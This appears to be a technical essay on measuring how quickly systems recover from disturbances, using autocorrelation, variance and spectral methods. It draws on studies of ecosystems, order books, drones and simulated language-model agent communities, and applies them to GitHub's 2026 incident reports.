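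*Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system* (Veraart, Faassen and colleagues, 2012) reports the same slowing in cyanobacteria, microbes that need light but are harmed by too much of it. Recovery from small disturbances slowed over a wide range of conditions as the light approached the level at which the population collapses. The paper concludes that chance events make the date of a collapse unpredictable, but that recovery rates may help rank systems from resilient to fragile. An operator can likewise use recovery times to decide which of several services needs attention first.

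The most extensive evidence from outside the laboratory is on vegetation. Researchers searched satellite records from 1992 to 2017 for sudden drops in vegetation density, such as those from drought or fire, and fitted an exponential to each recovery. They got usable fits for 11,538 disturbances at 10,620 places. For the same places, they calculated recovery rates from the variance and lag-1 autocorrelation of ordinary fluctuations, using formulas like those in the first section.

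The measured and calculated rates agreed well overall, though autocorrelation mostly underestimated recovery rates and variance mostly overestimated them. The agreement improved when the researchers kept only the disturbances whose recovery fitted an exponential well, so some of the mismatch came from poor measurements of recovery. *The influence of data gaps and outliers on resilience indicators* (2025) notes that the two calculated rates agree less with each other in dense vegetation such as tropical forest.

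The researchers repeated the comparison using vegetation greenness, a different satellite measure, and found a much weaker link between measured and calculated recovery. The choice of metric can therefore determine whether slow recovery is visible. The vegetation data also included hardly more than one disturbance per place, so the researchers could not follow changes in measured recovery over time and had to rely on the calculated rates. A busy online service does not have this limitation.

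### When a system sometimes fails to refill

In financial markets, as in agent ecosystems, recovery depends on the decisions of many independent participants. A large trade uses up some of the offers in an order book, and the book recovers if traders post new ones. *Limit-order book resiliency after effective market orders* (2016) reviews one analysis which found that, in more than 60% of cases, the book did not reliably refill after a large trade, and another which found that the number of offers and the gap between buying and selling prices returned to their initial levels within 20 updates of the best offers.

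These findings are hard to reconcile because the studies used different markets, methods and definitions of a large trade. According to the review, most of them looked only at aggressive orders, mainly those big enough to move the best price, although less aggressive orders make up the largest share of trades. The measured speed of the book's recovery therefore depends partly on which disturbances a study includes, so an operator should set the rule for including them before measuring recovery. The second finding also measures time in updates, so it does not show how many seconds recovery took.

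The response varies even within one market. *Order Flows and Limit Order Book Resiliency on the Meso-Scale* (2017) follows an order book through a representative 90 seconds. Traders sometimes replaced offers as quickly as others used them up, but at other times they withdrew their remaining offers as trades came in, and the book emptied faster than it would have from the trades alone. During one of these withdrawals, sellers heavily outnumbered buyers.

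An average recovery time that combines recoveries with failures to recover would describe neither. On a channel where agents trade with one another, the operator should also record the share of disturbances that end in a return to normal within a fixed time. If that share fell from 80% to 40%, the median time of the successful recoveries could stay at 30 seconds even though the market was failing to refill in time after 60% of disturbances instead of 20%.

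## Estimating recovery from ordinary fluctuations

Between incidents, a few slow requests or a small burst of traffic still push a service's metrics away from normal, and the metrics return at the same rate as after a small incident. An operator can therefore estimate the recovery rate from metrics recorded during normal operation.

### From autocorrelation to a recovery rate

The calculation starts from a series that the operator has already detrended and adjusted for load. Within a moving window, such as the last hour, the operator computes the lag-1 autocorrelation and rearranges the formula from the first section:

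λ = −ln(autocorrelation)/Δt

Here Δt is the time between readings. If readings come every 10 seconds and the autocorrelation is 0.37, λ is 0.1 per second and the relaxation time is 10 seconds. An autocorrelation of 0.61 would mean a relaxation time of 20 seconds.

The formula works only if readings are frequent enough. With a relaxation time of 10 seconds, a deviation almost disappears within a minute, so one-minute readings have an autocorrelation of about 0.002. The table shows how doubling the relaxation time from 10 to 20 seconds affects a one-hour window.

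| Time between readings | Autocorrelation at 10 s | Autocorrelation at 20 s | Standard error | Rise in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.905 | 0.951 | 0.007 | 6.5 |
| 10 seconds | 0.368 | 0.607 | 0.049 | 4.9 |
| 30 seconds | 0.050 | 0.223 | 0.091 | 1.9 |
| 60 seconds | 0.002 | 0.050 | 0.129 | 0.4 |

With one-minute readings, the doubling is invisible. A whole week of them would reveal it, but only if recovery stayed equally slow all week.

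Many monitoring systems store one-minute averages instead of single readings, which makes the estimated relaxation times too long. The autocorrelation of these averages would be 0.10 before the slowdown and 0.22 after it, so the formula would give relaxation times of 26 and 40 seconds instead of the true 10 and 20.

Very frequent readings also have a drawback, because each covers few requests and the resulting counting error lowers the autocorrelation. As with incomplete message logs, the remedy is to compare the autocorrelation at two time lags, since counting error lowers both by the same factor.

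The window also has to cover many relaxation times. Even with very frequent readings, the relative error of λ is about √(2/m), where m is the number of relaxation times in the window. An hour contains 360 relaxation times of 10 seconds, which gives an error of about 7%. A service with a relaxation time of 10 minutes would need a 60-hour window for the same precision. Neighbouring windows share most of their readings, so the curve of estimates looks smooth, and a steady rise over an afternoon may be based on only one or two independent measurements.

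### When the disturbances last longer

Long-lasting disturbances raise autocorrelation even when recovery has not changed. For example, if agents take on longer tasks, each task may send requests for 20 minutes instead of two, so demand arrives in longer bursts.

Morr and Boers (2023), in *Detection of Approaching Critical Transitions in Natural Systems Driven by Red Noise*, give the exact autocorrelation for this case. If the service recovers at rate λ and the disturbances fade at rate θ (theta), readings a time τ apart have the autocorrelation

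(λ·exp(−θτ) − θ·exp(−λτ))/(λ − θ)

The table applies this to readings one minute apart.

| Relaxation time of the service | Relaxation time of the bursts | Autocorrelation | Relaxation time from the simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 0.60 | 2.0 minutes |
| 1 minute | 2 minutes | 0.85 | 5.9 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 1 minute | 0.85 | 5.9 minutes |

The service is the same in the top two rows, yet its recovery appears three times slower in the second. The bottom two rows have the same autocorrelation at every time lag, because swapping λ and θ leaves the formula unchanged. If the service began recovering half as fast just as bursts became half as long, the operator would see no change in the autocorrelation.

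Variance doesn't help here, because it too stays the same when λ and θ are swapped and rises when bursts get longer. Real data often have this problem. Proverbio and colleagues found that the fluctuations in their honey bee hives were strongly persistent and far from normally distributed, and they list this among the likely reasons the warning signals performed poorly.

Morr and Boers estimate both rates by fitting the formula to the autocorrelation at several lags (up to three time steps in their applications). The fit yields two numbers but can't show which is the recovery rate, so they assume that disturbances fade faster than the system recovers. This assumption is common in climate science, but online services often violate it. If a service recovers in one minute from supplier faults that last ten minutes, the method would report a relaxation time of ten minutes.

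### Comparing a metric with its driver

An operator who can also record the disturbances has a better remedy. Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2023), in *Seeking more robust early warning signals for climate tipping points*, divide the spectrum of the metric by the spectrum of its driver, the outside influence that disturbs it. A spectrum describes how much of the variation in a series is slow and how much is fast.

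Their starting point is the usual equation, in which a metric's rate of change equals −λx plus the driver. Consider a single wave with angular frequency ω (omega), which is 2π divided by the length of the wave. The rate of change of the wave is ω times its height and runs a quarter of a cycle ahead of it. The driver has to supply both this change and the recovery term λx, which add like the two short sides of a right triangle. The driver's squared height is therefore (ω² + λ²) times the metric's, and the ratio of the spectra is

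metric/driver = 1/(ω² + λ²)

The ratio doesn't depend on the driver's own pattern. If bursts of demand become longer, slow waves grow by the same factor in the driver and the metric, so the ratio stays the same. Slower recovery raises the ratio, mostly for slow waves. When λ falls from 1 to 0.5 per minute, the ratio rises from 0.99 to 3.8 for hour-long waves but only from 0.19 to 0.22 for three-minute waves. In practice, the metric may be in milliseconds and the driver in requests per second, so the ratio also contains an unknown constant. That constant scales the ratio equally for all waves, so the operator can still fit the ratio's shape. The hour-long ratio is 5 times the three-minute one before the slowdown and 18 times after it.

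Clarke and colleagues tested the method on a simulated system that stayed at a fixed distance from its threshold while the noise became more persistent. Autocorrelation and variance both rose, falsely suggesting that the threshold was getting closer, while the ratio-based estimate showed no trend and stayed close to the true value. In another simulation, the system approached its threshold under very persistent noise. Autocorrelation showed no trend, but the ratio gave a clear warning. They also tried the method on five climate models in which parts of the Amazon forest die back abruptly, using air temperature as the driver. The method detected more of these shifts overall than autocorrelation or variance did, even though temperature is only one influence on a forest.

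The method needs a record of the driver that is as frequent as the metric's and long enough to contain many slow waves. It also needs the right driver. Clarke and colleagues warn that a change in a wrongly chosen driver can look like a change in λ.

For an online service, the natural choice of driver is first-attempt load, or a supplier's error rate if that supplier causes most disturbances. Total load would be a serious mistake because it includes the system's own reaction. In the earlier message channel, each message triggers 0.9 others and an after-effect lasts one second. The ratio gives the true relaxation time of 10 seconds when the driver is outside messages, but only 1 second when it is all messages, because the replies that prolong a disturbance are then counted as part of the driver.

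### Drones with damaged propellers

Another choice is which metric to analyse. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* explains that autocorrelation can act as a warning only if the chosen metric strongly reflects the pattern that is losing its stability. Drone experiments show how to look for such a metric in a self-correcting system.

van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2026), in *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems*, flew a small autonomous drone with four rotors. They damaged one propeller at a time, by 10% or 15% of the blade, and compared the results with flights on intact propellers. The drone consistently lost control at around 30% damage, shooting upwards while its rotor speeds oscillated wildly. At 15% it sometimes did so during demanding manoeuvres. At 10% it followed almost the same path as an undamaged drone.

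The researchers analysed 247 flights of about a minute each, in which the drone hovered, flew circles or flew between the corners of a box, sometimes in wind from a large fan. They sampled each rotor's speed 500 times a second, subtracted a moving average of three readings and computed the autocorrelation in 0.6-second windows. Because neighbouring windows overlap, they kept only the median autocorrelation for each rotor in each flight.

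They then calculated a probability of superiority, the chance that a randomly chosen median from the damaged flights exceeds a randomly chosen one from the undamaged flights. It was 0.59 at 10% damage and 0.76 at 15%, compared with 0.5 if damage had no effect. Both differences are statistically significant, but a single flight is very weak evidence at 10% damage, since the undamaged drone would have the higher value in about 41% of pairs. The typical rise in autocorrelation was 0.006 at 10% damage and 0.027 at 15%, so the researchers needed hundreds of medians to establish the smaller effect.

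Two features of the study probably make the effect look smaller than it is. The comparison mixes the damaged rotor with the three intact ones, which changed little. It also excludes flights that ended in a crash, which were the least stable.

#### Why the researchers measured rotor speed

A drone's controller is software that reads the sensors and adjusts the rotors to keep the drone on course. It compensates for growing damage, so the flight path looks normal until the controller can no longer cope. The compensation is visible in the rotor speed, which the controller adjusts directly. In wind, van Beers and colleagues could still clearly detect 15% damage but found it hard to distinguish 10% damage from a change in the wind. Longer bursts of demand create the same problem in agent ecosystems.

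The values are meaningful only when compared with those of a healthy drone. The researchers chose the window so that an undamaged drone's autocorrelation would be around 0.5, which leaves room for it to rise. Putting 0.5 into the formula for λ gives a relaxation time of 3 milliseconds, which mostly reflects the three-reading average. The indicator also doesn't measure how far the drone is from the threshold. If the baseline drone is already close to instability, it may lose control before the autocorrelation rises noticeably.

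A second drone, with simpler control software and a human pilot, could hover with 55% of a blade damaged, and its autocorrelation also rose with damage. The safe level of damage therefore depends on the controller as well as the propeller. *Early warning signals for loss of control*, the study's 2025 preprint, shows in a simulated example that delay alone can make a stable controlled system unstable, because the controller keeps reacting to conditions that have already changed.

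#### Autoscalers and rate limiters

Online services have controllers too. An autoscaler adds servers when load rises and removes them when it falls, and a rate limiter refuses requests above a set limit. Both protect latency, so latency may stay normal while the service becomes less stable. By analogy with the drone, an operator should analyse how many servers the autoscaler requests and how many requests the rate limiter refuses.

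Suppose an autoscaler corrects half of the capacity gap every minute, but acts on a measurement that is one minute old. Deviations in the number of servers fade with a relaxation time of about 3 minutes. If the measurement is two minutes old, perhaps because new servers take longer to start, the relaxation time is 16 minutes. If it is three minutes old, the swings grow instead of fading. In a pool with plenty of idle servers, latency would barely change in the first two cases.

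Lag-1 autocorrelation can also understate how much recovery has slowed when a metric shows such swings. When the relaxation time in this example rises from 3 to 16 minutes, the one-minute autocorrelation rises only from 0.67 to 0.80, which the formula would convert to a rise from 2.5 to 4.5 minutes. Even if the autoscaler corrected slightly more than half of the gap, so that the swings never faded, the autocorrelation would be only 0.81. An oscillating system is on the other side of its average half a cycle later, so a strong negative correlation at that lag is a clearer sign of slow recovery. In the example, the lowest correlation falls from −0.25 to −0.70.

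#### Warnings before a crash

The drone follow-up, *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors*, tried to predict 91 individual losses of control on four drones. Pilots provoked most of them with a very fast spin. The software compares recent autocorrelation values with two reference sets, one from normal flight and one near 1, the value theory predicts just before control is lost. Several detectors make this comparison at the same time, each using a window of a different length. Those with shorter windows react earlier, and the gaps between the detectors' alarms give an estimate of the time left before control is lost.

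The longest warning came 0.9 seconds before loss of control, and the average on one drone was 0.44 seconds. That is short for a person but long for software that corrects the drone thousands of times a second. On another drone, the method detected all 34 losses of control and wrongly flagged 2 of 11 normal flights. It did equally well with an assumed range of 0.9 to 1 in place of the values measured near loss of control, so it did not need examples of failure. That matters for agent ecosystems, where collapses are rare.

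The same settings also detected all eight uncontrolled climbs on two other drones, but the estimated times were off by an average of 3.1 seconds on one and 0.7 seconds on the other. To choose the windows, the researchers still had to know roughly how quickly loss of control develops, and they had many flights to tune on. They also excluded sudden events such as collisions, which give no gradual warning. An operator should not expect to get a service's warning time by simply scaling a drone's.

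### Simulated societies of language-model agents

In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked directly for critical slowing down in a simulated community of language-model agents, all running on GPT-4o. Each simulated day, agents chose a factory to work in and exchanged messages, and they could give each other resources, attack each other or raise new members. An agent that could not cover its daily consumption disappeared. In the main experiments, the factories could produce at most 25 units a day and each agent consumed about one.

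To change agents' values in the slowing-down test, the researchers gave each agent a 50% chance of receiving a written instruction to reject benevolence, power or tradition. They compared these communities with ones that had no such instructions. Communities started with between 3 and 33 agents. Using only runs in which the community did not collapse, the researchers subtracted the average from the daily number of agents and correlated each day's deviation with the next day's.

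| Instruction | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Gap between stable population and point of no return |
|---|---|---|
| Reject benevolence | 0.993 | 5.4 agents |
| Reject power | 0.989 | 11.2 agents |
| None | 0.985 | 19.0 agents |
| Reject tradition | 0.958 | 21.4 agents |

The last column comes from a separate calculation of how the population tends to change at each size. A community that falls below the point of no return tends to keep shrinking. The two measures rank the four conditions in the same order, as critical slowing down would predict. But both come from the same simulations, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

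Growth is the larger problem, because Zhang and colleagues subtracted the average population but describe no step that removes a trend. A community that grew by exactly one agent a day would have an autocorrelation of 1 under this method, however quickly it recovered from disturbances. Many of the simulated communities started small and grew towards a stable size, so growth must account for part of these very high values. The differences between conditions may therefore partly reflect how fast communities grew. For example, agents told to reject tradition accepted newcomers more readily, and their communities reached a stable size sooner.

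In the researchers' favour, a small community growing back to its stable size is itself recovering, and slow growth could mean a low recovery rate. They could have tested this by fitting that return directly, as the yeast researchers did, and then computing the autocorrelation only for the days after the population had settled. The experiment shows that the agents' instructions affect how stable a community is, but it is weak evidence that autocorrelation can detect the change in stability.

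### Do the measures agree?

Every estimate from fluctuations depends on assumptions about the disturbances. Recovery times after incidents depend much less on those assumptions, so an operator should trust a signal more when autocorrelation, variance and incident recovery change together. If the relaxation time doubles while the shocks stay the same, the variance and the time to half-recovery after an incident should both double, and the autocorrelation should rise by the amount the formula predicts. Other combinations of changes suggest causes other than slower recovery alone.

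| Autocorrelation | Variance | Recovery after incidents | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Slower | Slower recovery |
| Rises | Rises | Unchanged | Longer-lasting disturbances |
| Unchanged | Rises | Unchanged | Larger shocks |
| Rises | Falls | Unchanged | Less counting error as traffic grows |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Slower | Different incidents, or a controller that steadies the metric |

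Recovery has to be compared at matched load. A busier server also recovers more slowly, so all three measures could show slower recovery that is due entirely to load.

Even agreement at matched load shows only that recovery has slowed. Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues, in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, point out that systems can lose resilience without any tipping point, and call for separate tests of whether one exists. An operator needs more certainty before taking more disruptive action. Proverbio and colleagues note that even an imperfect alert could help beekeepers if it came a month early and let them take preventive action. Similarly, a rise in autocorrelation and variance may be reason enough to tighten the limit on retries for a week, since this causes little disruption. Cutting off a group of agents is much more disruptive, so an operator should first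 confirm the slowdown with recovery times from real incidents.

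## A worked case from GitHub's incident reports of 2026

GitHub, a website where programmers store software and work on it together, publishes a monthly report on its incidents. Its traffic grew very quickly in 2026, and it attributes much of the growth to coding agents, so its reports can be used to test the earlier steps.

### How fast load and capacity grew

In October 2025, GitHub started work on a tenfold increase in capacity. By February 2026, it had decided to design for thirty times its scale at the time. GitHub (2026) attributes this mainly to a change in how people build software, with a sharp rise in work by agents since the second half of December 2025.

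The table combines the monthly figures in that post from April with those in GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026).

| Activity per month | By April | August | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved changes) | 1.4 billion | 2.9 billion | 2.1-fold |
| Merged pull requests (accepted proposals for a change) | 90 million | 130 million | 1.4-fold |
| New repositories (projects) | 20 million | 24 million | 1.2-fold |

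Load therefore doubled if measured by commits, but rose by only a fifth if measured by new repositories. If a service's errors had doubled over these months, its error rate would be unchanged per commit but about two thirds higher per new repository. Commits have since grown even faster. By late October they had reached 7.4 billion a month, six times as many as a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU cores*.

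The mix of work also changed. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026) reports that agents started 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March, and that their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to over 40%. These figures imply that total pull requests grew from about 108 million to at most 275 million, and that the number people started less than doubled.

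Some of the load came from software updates rather than from more people or agents. In early February, updates to two popular applications unintentionally made them send more than ten times as much read traffic. GitHub explained in March that the increase appeared gradually, as users installed the new versions.

GitHub also more than doubled its effective capacity in four months, according to its May update. If load doubled too, overall utilisation stayed about the same. But the site-wide figure is a poor guide to any one component, and the 17 August outage began in a component that had not grown with the rest.

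### Did recovery slow between May and August?

GitHub's May 2026 report describes nine incidents with a median duration of 114 minutes, and its August 2026 report describes five with a median of 455 minutes.

A rank test compares the length of every August incident with that of every May incident. The August incident was longer in 39 of the 45 pairs. Of the 2,002 ways to divide the 14 durations into groups of five and nine, 58 give a result at least this lopsided in either direction, so such a result would occur about 3% of the time if the month made no difference.

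That looks like slower recovery, but May and August are only two of the months available. The next table adds January to April, June and July 2026. Its last column counts the incidents that GitHub attributes at least partly to heavy load, a traffic surge or a capacity limit. This sorting is a judgement, and a stricter reader would classify a few incidents differently.

| Month | Incidents | Median (minutes) | Longest (minutes) | Load or capacity involved |
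|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2 | 73 | 100 | 1 |
| February | 6 | 74.5 | 353 | 2 |
| March | 4 | 121 | 175 | 1 |
| April | 10 | 212.5 | 936 | 4 |
| May | 9 | 114 | 229 | 2 |
| June | 6 | 67.5 | 126 | 2 |
| July | 8 | 159 | 558 | 2 |
| August | 5 | 455 | 642 | 4 |

When August is compared with April instead of May, August's incidents were longer in 34 of 50 pairs, and a difference that large would occur by chance about 31% of the time. A version of the rank test that compares all eight months at once gives a p-value of 0.13. Although commits doubled between April and August, incidents from May to August were longer than those from January to April in only 55% of pairs.

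The number of incidents does not show a steady trend either. *GitHub availability report* (Oleksy, 2026) lists two in September, and the latest report (Oleksy, 2026), published on 13 November, lists eight in October.

#### What the durations include

As in most incident records, the stated durations include repair time and often differ from how long users had trouble. An audit log incident on 1 April is listed at 4 minutes, but the log was unavailable for 28. On 6 May, agent sessions failed for 11 minutes, but the incident stayed open for 38 while the team checked that everything worked. Using the periods of impact GitHub gives for May raises the median from 114 to 134 minutes and the p-value for the comparison with August's stated durations from 0.03 to 0.04.

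The gap between an announced recovery and the end of an incident can be much larger. Pingoru's *GitHub Outage History*, a copy of GitHub's status page, lists a minor incident on 23 September that lasted 18 hours and 44 minutes. It also shows that GitHub announced after 46 minutes that the affected database copies were back and its API was no longer degraded.

The monthly reports also leave out most incidents. The unofficial status-page tally *Is GitHub Cooked?* lists 37 for February, while the monthly report describes six. A change in which incidents GitHub writes up could therefore move the median by itself.

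The incidents are also not independent, although the rank test assumes they are. Repair work after the 5 May incident introduced the faulty configuration that caused another incident the next morning.

Comparing similar faults avoids some of these problems. GitHub's assistant Copilot depends on AI models run by other companies, and failures at these providers caused incidents of 100 minutes in May, 55 in June, 128 in August and 75 in October. These durations show no clear trend, and they probably depend mostly on how long each provider took to repair its own service.

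#### Incidents that involved load

The 18 incidents in the table's last column lasted about as long as the other 32, with medians of 113 and 119 minutes. But among the 18, the four in August had a median of 525 minutes, compared with 80 for the 14 earlier ones. When each August incident is compared with each earlier one, the August incident lasted longer in 51 of 56 pairs, which would happen by chance about 1% of the time.

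This is the strongest sign of slowing in the record, although it comes from sorting the incidents after reading about them. It doesn't show a structural loss of recovery, because load-driven slowing would also lengthen the incidents that involve load and leave others, such as expired certificates, about as long as before. GitHub publishes no load series to compare the incidents with, so the next step is to look at what slowed each recovery.

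### The August incidents by mechanism

#### 6 August: a routine deployment (10 hours 42 minutes)

GitHub Actions runs automated jobs, such as testing new code. On 6 August, engineers deployed new software to the part that turns events into jobs. Replacing the running copies briefly reduced capacity at one site, and traffic moved to the other sites, which were already near their limits. The programs that carry traffic between services ran short of processing power and memory, and the failure spread.

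The incident began with a temporary loss of headroom that would probably have gone unnoticed at half the load. The deployment's contents were harmless, since rolling it back did not help.

Recovery then exposed a different fault, in which runners, the machines that carry out jobs, received jobs that GitHub had already revoked and kept retrying them instead of taking valid work. This bug would slow recovery at any load once revoked jobs were in the queue, but like the retries in the earlier backlog example, it would do the most harm when headroom was small.

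Engineers spent roughly two hours adding capacity and throttling incoming work, and a large backlog still remained. Much of the rest of the incident was therefore probably spent clearing that backlog while some runners were stuck. Some self-hosted runners, which customers operate, never recovered on their own, and engineers had to fix them by hand.

#### 17 August: a traffic peak and a retry bug (7 hours 35 minutes)

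A new traffic peak pushed one data centre's load balancers, which distribute requests among servers, past their limits. A helper program reached its limit on simultaneous requests and did not scale up, because the autoscaling rules considered only the service beside it. Several load balancers then ran out of network connections, and logins and other authentication checks failed across many services.

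The lost headroom was in the helper program and the load balancers. An operator who measured utilisation from the main service's processors would have overestimated the spare capacity.

The retry bug was in client software, which responded to errors by sending more authentication requests. It would multiply traffic after an error at any load, though at low load the servers might absorb the extra requests. GitHub says that most services recovered earlier in the day and that some Copilot services took longer because of the retry loop. This difference between services that shared the same overload suggests that the bug accounts for part of the delay.

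Recovery was broad and immediate once engineers stopped the load-balancer processes on the overloaded machines and blocked the requests that triggered retries. We would expect this if retries were sustaining the overload. But GitHub describes the two actions as a single step, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

GitHub's chief technology officer called the outages of 6 and 17 August "capacity failures at their core". That explains how they began, but GitHub's description of the stuck runners and the retry loop shows that more capacity would not have removed every cause of the slow recovery.

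#### 20 August: a provider outage and a fixed processing limit (9 hours 54 minutes)

Copilot's coding agent stores its task statuses in a database that another company manages. When one region of that database failed, reads and writes slowed. The programs that write status updates work through a fixed number of partitions (parallel queues), so with slower writes they could process fewer updates.

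Suppose there are 100 partitions, each handling one update at a time, and a write takes 20 milliseconds. Together they can process 5,000 updates a second, so they keep up if 3,000 arrive. If a write takes 50 milliseconds, the limit falls to 2,000 a second, and the backlog grows by 1,000 a second even though demand has not changed. Once writes are fast again, the backlog from each hour of slow writes takes half an hour to clear. At 1,500 arrivals a second, the same slowdown would cause no backlog.

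The backlog therefore came from a loss of headroom caused by lower capacity, not higher load. A separate fault in a storage setting slowed the failover from the failed region to another, and the first attempts to switch had no effect. That delay would have been the same under low load.

#### 26 August: a burst and no circuit breaker (2 hours 50 minutes)

During a daily peak, a burst of events reached a shared database that was already running near its limit. Queries slowed, and Actions jobs failed to start. GitHub says its shared infrastructure had not kept up with the growth of Actions, so this incident is the clearest case of lost headroom.

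The system also lacked an automatic circuit breaker, which would have cut incoming work at the first signs of stress. Its absence has no effect at low load, but during this incident engineers had to throttle by hand, and their first limits were too high to protect the database. They later raised the limits slowly to avoid overloading it again.

When a copy of the database falls behind, the service sends queries to the main database instead, which adds to the pressure on it. GitHub plans to limit this fallback, which suggests a feedback loop inside the system. The company writes that the burst pushed the database past its "tipping point", but it does not say whether the database would have recovered at the load it had handled just before the burst. That recovery would distinguish plain overload from a metastable failure.

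In a similar incident on 4 May, a routine change to a large table had been running for hours when traffic rose towards its weekly peak, and the two together used up the database's connections. Engineers paused the change, and removing that load was enough for services to recover shortly afterwards. The incident lasted 55 minutes. In August the extra load came from customers and engineers could not simply switch it off, so the longer recovery does not prove that the database had become less able to recover.

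The remaining August incident lasted 2 hours and 8 minutes and was a failure at the provider of the AI model Kimi K3. It did not involve a capacity shortage at GitHub or a fault in GitHub's software.

### May faults that load did not cause

On 6 May, nearly every attempt to start a new comment thread while reviewing a pull request failed. Each thread gets a number, and one table still stored these numbers in 32 bits, which allow about 4.3 billion values. The failures began when the numbers exceeded the table's limit. Engineers had to change the table in every part of the database, and the incident lasted 3 hours and 39 minutes.

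Growth made this failure happen sooner, because more threads use up the numbers faster. The load that day had no effect on it, and doubling the servers would not have helped.

On 26 May, an automated review suspended the account that Actions uses to identify itself. All new jobs failed for 96 minutes, until engineers restored the account. Jobs that had to download certain components kept failing for another 40 minutes because other parts of the system had cached the account's suspended status. Timed from when the cause was removed, recovery took 40 of the 136 minutes, and its length depended on the stale caches rather than on a queue.

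Both incidents count in May's median of 114 minutes, but neither is evidence of how quickly GitHub clears a backlog. As with a changing mix of requests, having fewer such faults in later months could by itself raise the median.

### A rough estimate from two backlogs

A few reports give both when the fault ended and when the backlog cleared. On 5 March, a faulty setting delayed nearly all Actions jobs from 16:24. Jobs ran successfully again from 17:24, and the queue was clear by 19:30. The fault lasted 60 minutes, and the backlog took another 126 minutes to clear.

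If no jobs ran during the fault and new ones arrived at a steady rate, the backlog equals the arrival rate times the length of the fault. After the fault, the backlog shrinks at a rate equal to the spare capacity. The drain time divided by the fault time is therefore ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is utilisation. A ratio of 2.1 gives a utilisation of about 68%.

At 23:05 on 19 July, an expired certificate stopped some runners from connecting. Recovery began at 02:45, and the backlog was gone by 03:55, so the fault lasted 220 minutes and clearing the backlog took another 70. The same formula gives 70/290, or 24%. Taken at face value, this figure would mean that Actions had become much better at clearing backlogs.

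However, the two cases are not comparable. The March fault occurred on a Thursday during the American working day and affected nearly all jobs, while the July fault began on a Sunday evening in the United States and affected only certain types of runner. GitHub's load is much lower on weekends. The July result also depends on how many jobs timed out and left the queue, since these departures shorten the time it takes to drain.

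The number of incidents also varies by day of the week. Of the 1,125 incidents that Is GitHub Cooked? counts since March 2016, only 71 began on a weekend, so an average weekday has had about six times as many as an average weekend day. Higher load on weekdays could explain this, but engineers also make most of their changes on weekdays, which could explain it too. Because load and deployments rise and fall together, their effects can't be separated using a list of incidents alone.

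### The data that would settle the question

GitHub would need to publish, or analyse internally, four series for each affected component, minute by minute:

- **First-attempt load.** This would show whether the August incidents happened at higher demand than the earlier ones. Commits are a poor substitute, since an updated application can multiply its requests without any new commits.
- **Capacity.** It should be the limit of the component that failed, such as the helper program on 17 August, and it should include the temporary losses during deployments.
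- **Backlog.** Dividing its rate of decline after each fault by headroom would make March and August comparable.
- **Retries.** For 6 August, the important count is the attempts that runners spent on revoked jobs. For 17 August, it is the number of authentication requests per first attempt, before and after engineers blocked them.

GitHub would also have to give the minute at which each cause ended and include the incidents that its monthly reports leave out.

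In these series, if recovery slowed only because load used up headroom, the March and August backlogs would shrink at the same rate per unit of headroom. If the stuck runners were a structural loss of recovery, the August backlog would shrink more slowly per unit of headroom, and this difference would disappear after GitHub deployed its fix, even at a higher load.

Some of GitHub's changes could help test whether too little headroom was the main problem. In August, it moved a third of Actions jobs to spare capacity, which cut peak processor use in a cache cluster from 98% to 80%. If the cluster behaved like the single server in the earlier queueing example, its relaxation time would be about 110 times shorter at 80% than at 98%. A real cluster has many servers and would improve by a different factor, but if headroom was the main problem, recovery from small disturbances should have become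 visibly faster within days.

GitHub estimates that the change gave the cluster three months of headroom. Commits grew by about 20% a month between April and August, and load growing at that pace would take the cluster from 80% to 100% in about five weeks. Either the cache's load grows more slowly than commits, or the headroom will run out sooner than GitHub expects. A minute-by-minute record of the cache's first-attempt load would show which is true.
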